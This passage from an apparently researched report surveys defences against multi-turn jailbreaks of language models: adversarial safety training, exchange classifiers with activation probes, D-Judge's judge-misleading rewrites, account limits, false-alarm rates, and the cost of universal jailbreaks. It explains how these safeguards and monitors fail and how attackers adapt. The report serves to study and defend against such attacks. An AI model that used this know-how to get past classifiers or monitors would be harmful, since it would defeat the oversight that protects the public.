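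On Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, the trained attacker's success rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5%. The success rates of two multi-turn attacks not used in the training also fell, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. Scores for general ability barely changed. Guo and colleagues say the method uses about 17% more tokens than training on the last turn alone, but the increase is 20% by their own counts (2,158 and 1,792).

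The effect on harmless requests is unclear. XSTest checks whether models refuse safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Wrong refusals on it fall from 0.283 to 0.231 in the results table, yet according to the text, over-refusal rose by 5.62%. The two figures may measure different things, but a developer would need to know which to rely on.

The attacker could respond to replies within a conversation, but its training ended before the final version of the target existed. Its attacks were also strongest on the third turn and weakened steadily up to the eighth, so they provide little evidence of what the trained model would do on the twentieth.

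*SaFeR-Steer* applies a similar idea to models that handle both images and text. It turned single requests into conversations of up to ten turns, with one model playing the user and another writing careful replies. It kept 12,934 conversations in which every reply was safe and the replies were helpful on average, and trained a student model to imitate them. In the last stage, a tutor model graded each of the student's replies and wrote the next message to exploit any weakness it found.

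The reward for a whole conversation combines its worst reply with its average one:

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{r}$$

If nine replies score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.9, which hides the failure. With $\lambda$ set to 0.5, the reward drops to 0.45.

The share of conversations that met the safety standard rose from 24.66% to 64.89% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 12.55% to 55.58% for one with 3 billion. Helpfulness also rose, so the models weren't just refusing more. On SafeMT, a test that other researchers had built, the smaller model's safety score rose from 42.26 to 67.02.

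Most of the gain came from the demonstrations. Imitating single exchanges gave the smaller model a safety score of 21.77, and imitating whole conversations gave it 41.61. The last stage raised this to about 55.5, but removing the tutor's adaptive messages from that stage lowered the score by only 4.5 points. A developer who lacks the resources to train against a live attacker could therefore still get much of the benefit.

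The advantage over single-turn training was also much smaller for the larger model. The best single-turn method scored 55.19 on that model, less than ten points behind, while the gap on the smaller model was 23 points. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the gap might shrink further in commercial models.

The safety standard is fairly forgiving because it only requires replies to average 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3. A ten-turn conversation with nine replies scored 3 and one scored 1 would pass, even though the researchers count any reply below 2 as a failure in their survival analysis. They also report improvements on stricter measures, including the share of conversations with any unsafe reply.

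### Classifiers that read the exchange

A classifier is a separate program that can stop a reply the model has already started to write. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply, both trained on examples generated from a written set of rules. The system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

It also had a structural weakness, because neither classifier received the whole exchange. If the reader asks "which sister leaves?" and the assistant answers "the younger one", the answer alone contains nothing to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply as the model writes it, in the context of the conversation.

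This took 50% more compute, so the researchers added a probe as a first check. The probe, like those used to study harmfulness in hidden states, monitors the protected model's internal activity. It needs almost no extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. When the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also evaluates the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome.

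To test each version, Anthropic asked outside testers to find a strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
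|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, cheap one first | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system costs far less to run than the older one. It is less certain that it is more secure, because it faced far fewer attempts. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments to testers changed over time.

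Anthropic's updated version of the older design had already cut refusals from 0.38% to 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the drop to 0.05%. The 0.05% figure was measured over a month in which the final system labelled real traffic without blocking any of it.

No tester in the paid programme found a way to get all eight answers out of either of the last two systems. However, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, which work across most requests on a subject, for the version with two exchange classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say it took substantial effort and automated tools. The classifiers cover only one family of dangers, so they don't protect against requests for fake reviews, for example.

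A defence can be useful even when an attack gets past it, because an attacker who has to disguise everything may end up with a much less capable assistant. Two attacks of the kind that evaded the older design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The difference between them suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

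A detector that tracks risk across a whole conversation can stop fewer attacks than one that examines each message and reply separately. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. Two detectors designed to track risk across turns reduced this only to 50.2% and 54.2%, while the best of three detectors that examine each message and reply separately reduced it to 40.4%. *D-Judge* used each detector's original settings, so the best one may have stopped more attacks because it flags more messages of all kinds, including harmless ones. A fair comparison would first adjust the detectors to flag the same share of harmless messages.

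### Spoiling the feedback

Automated attacks such as PAIR rely on a judge's score to write the next message. D-Judge, a defence from Gong and colleagues, makes that score misleading. A small model rewords each of the target's replies so that a judge rates it as more harmful, without changing its meaning. The attacking program may then build on a message that failed, or stop because the score wrongly indicates success.

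Gong and colleagues trained the rewriter on pairs of replies that meant the same thing but received different harmfulness scores. Another model checks whether the original reply and the rewrite each imply the other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

| Attack on GPT-4o | No defence | Best conventional detector | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 54.7% | 12.0% |
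| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 54.1% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 24.1% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 40.4% | 8.6% |

The success rates come from the target's original replies, since the reworded ones would have misled the researchers' own judge too.

Part of D-Judge's effect depends on the attacker stopping too soon. When X-Teaming continued after reaching the maximum score, its success rate against D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. The attacker's choice of judge also mattered. On a four-point scoring scale, X-Teaming succeeded against D-Judge 6.4% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 34.8% with GPT-5.4. Both rates were well below those without a defence, which were 51.6% and 65.2% respectively.

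D-Judge's rewording would probably not fool a human attacker. The reader of the novel wants to know which sister leaves, and can see whether the reply names her. Rewording can't hide that without changing the meaning, which D-Judge is designed not to do. If the model gives the restricted answer, D-Judge passes it on in different words. Gong and colleagues tested only automated attackers, and they acknowledge that the method is unlikely to work against prompts that someone has perfected on another model.

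The rewriting would slow replies for every user. It takes 5.4 milliseconds per token, and an ordinary reply needs 1.5 attempts on average, so a 400-token answer would arrive about three seconds later. Scores on a general test of conversation fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, but a language model grades that test, and D-Judge may have misled it. On a test of following instructions that doesn't rely on a language model for grading, performance was almost unchanged.

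D-Judge would also interfere with honest testing. In 56.4% of cases, its rewrites raised the score from a StrongREJECT judge, which is meant to ignore empty replies that only sound harmful. An outside evaluator using an automated judge on a product with this defence could report many jailbreaks that never happened. The provider would need to give evaluators the original replies, and do its own monitoring before replies are rewritten.

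### Limits on persistence

A provider can also end a conversation, limit the number of messages, suspend an account, or keep the model's earlier refusals in its input. Developers have published much less about how well these measures work than about training and classifiers, but the evidence on how attacks work gives some idea.

Ending a conversation takes the history away from the attacker. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, removing the history prevented about a quarter of the violations, so most attacks would still succeed without it. The user also remembers what worked and can start a new chat with a better question. Ending conversations is therefore most useful when the provider's monitoring links one conversation to the next.

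Keeping refusals in the conversation history closes a gap that Crescendo used when its program edited or withdrew messages the model had refused. Inserted refusals made Llama-3-8B less compliant, but Jordan found that on some Claude models an earlier refusal raised compliance with certain mild requests, so a developer would have to measure the effect on its own model. Someone whose harmless question the model mistakenly refused might also find it harder to get an answer by explaining what they meant.

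Rate limits mostly affect automated attacks. Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 altered copies of a request. With a limit of 100 messages a day, sending them all would take one account 100 days, or 20 accounts five days. A person typing for an afternoon might never reach the limit. Like the other limits in this group, rate limits don't stop users who succeed on their first try, as many of the criminals whose logs Cisco Talos read seem to have done.

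Suspending accounts makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. If a monitor detects 5% of an attacker's messages and the provider suspends the account at the first detection, the chance of sending 50 messages without being caught is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. But under the same rule, a customer who sends 2,000 harmless messages a year, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, would have a 63% chance of losing their account within the year. Providers therefore need to wait for repeated flags or a human review before suspending an account, which gives attackers more time. GAO's investigators had accounts suspended and still obtained their plans.

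A less drastic response is to be stricter with suspicious users. When OpenAI considers an account higher risk, it makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests and gives its monitoring systems more context to examine. This spares most users the extra refusals, but a security researcher whose normal work looks suspicious may get many of them. An attacker who opens a new account may escape the stricter treatment until the provider recognises them.

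### How false alarms add up

A monitor that rarely makes a mistake on one message can still interrupt many long conversations, because its false alarms add up over turns just as a judge's errors do over tries. If the errors are independent, the same formula gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation:

| False alarms per harmless turn | 10 turns | 40 turns | 100 turns |
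|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.38% | 3.7% | 14.1% | 31.7% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.4% |

At 0.5%, the monitor interrupts about 18% of harmless 40-turn conversations. The first two rows use the refusal rates Anthropic reported for its newest and original classifiers. Those rates cover all traffic, including any real attacks, so the true false-alarm rates are probably slightly lower.

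In practice, the errors cluster around certain users and conversations. A chemistry student may set off the monitor every evening, while someone who asks for recipes never does. If the monitor rereads the whole conversation each time, a sentence that triggered it on turn 3 is still there on turn 4 and may trigger it again. As a result, fewer conversations are affected than you would expect from the table, but the people in them may be unable to continue at all.

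Waiting for a second flag before acting reduces false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, only 1.7% of harmless 40-turn conversations would collect at least two flags. But the rule also misses more short attacks. If the monitor flags 10% of an attacker's turns, it has a 65% chance of catching a ten-turn attack when one flag is enough, but only a 26% chance when two are required.

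The consequence of a flag matters as much as its frequency. In Anthropic's newest system, the probe flags about one exchange in 18, which would be too many if each flag caused a refusal. But a flag only sends the exchange to the second classifier, and the system refuses one in 2,000. The remaining mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across topics. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

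OpenAI expects some over-refusal from Astra's safeguards. Before release, it warned users that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the safeguards to interfere more at launch than it ultimately intends. That may be a reasonable choice for a model with Astra's hacking ability, but OpenAI did not say how much legitimate work it expected to interrupt, so outsiders can't judge the tradeoff.

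### Rerunning the test with the defence on

The simplest check is to run the original persistence test twice, first with the defence off and then with it on, using the same requests, model version, judge and message budget. Messages that a filter blocks should count towards the budget, because the attacker still learns something from being blocked.

Tests must also let the attacker adapt. An earlier version of Franco's study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), found that the models resisted fixed disguises almost completely, and that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining failures. A developer who tested only the fixed disguises would have thought the problem was almost solved.

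How an attacker adapts depends on the defence. For a model trained against an attacker, adapting means training that attacker further against the finished model. For D-Judge, it means letting people read the replies. People testing a classifier need enough time to learn what the system blocks. It is sensible to tell testers how the defence works, because real attackers may eventually find out, and a test that relies on their ignorance would then be out of date.

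Defences used together need testing both separately and in combination. Gong and colleagues found that D-Judge and circuit breakers worked better together than either did alone. Two filters that miss the same attacks would add little to each other, even if each performed well alone. Anthropic's probe takes little compute and is also valuable alongside external classifiers, because its scores agreed less closely with theirs than theirs did with one another.

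The same test should include long conversations with no harmful aim, preferably on subjects close to the restricted ones. For the reading app, these could be discussions of the novel's style that never ask for the ending. The evaluator should measure the share of these conversations that the defence interrupts or makes noticeably worse. Refusal tests such as XSTest can't provide this figure because they use single prompts. If the defence interrupts none of 300 independent conversations, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true interruption rate is below about 1%.

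### Time and cost to success

With enough attempts, the success rate can approach 100% against good and bad defences alike, so the effort an attacker needs may be a more informative measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and more than seven hours on the second. The first attack was already public, while the second required a new method.

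That is about a fortyfold improvement, but it comes from one successful attack on each system, on one of the best-defended subjects. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and other subjects are often much easier to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of its red team, the time was about 10 minutes for less protected kinds of request. The time varied between companies, from around 30 minutes to five hours.

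More capable models were not reliably harder to break in a public competition that the UK AI Security Institute analysed. General ability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences.

The institute's later tests still produced results within a working day. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team responding to a refusal with thousands of automated prompts until the model complied. The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests on GPT-5.5 in six hours.

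Estimating the cost of a successful attack in dollars makes models easier to compare. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran the same automated attacks on four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests on a subject, and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find one. Breaking Grok 4.5 across all the subjects tested cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

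These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the UK institute also broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before its release, sometimes within hours. The institute's testers had extensive access that ordinary users lack. The prices can still be correct, because they come from a cheap automated search rather than from well-informed experts.

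The average time to break a defence is misleading if it leaves out the testers who failed. Suppose ten testers work for up to 20 hours each, and three succeed, after 4, 9 and 15 hours. The successful testers took 9.3 hours on average, but the whole group worked for 168 hours, or 56 hours per success. The 56-hour figure is a better guide to how much effort it takes to break the defence.

In tests of Anthropic's final classifier system, the only high-risk vulnerability took its finder 30 hours, while all the testers together worked 1,736 hours. One success gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. If successes arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 300 to nearly 70,000 hours of testing per success.

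A jailbreak only has to be discovered once. After someone publishes it, the next user needs only minutes to apply it, as the institute's experts did with the first system. Defence therefore includes fixing known jailbreaks quickly and checking that the fixes work. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, but the institute couldn't confirm how well the final version worked.
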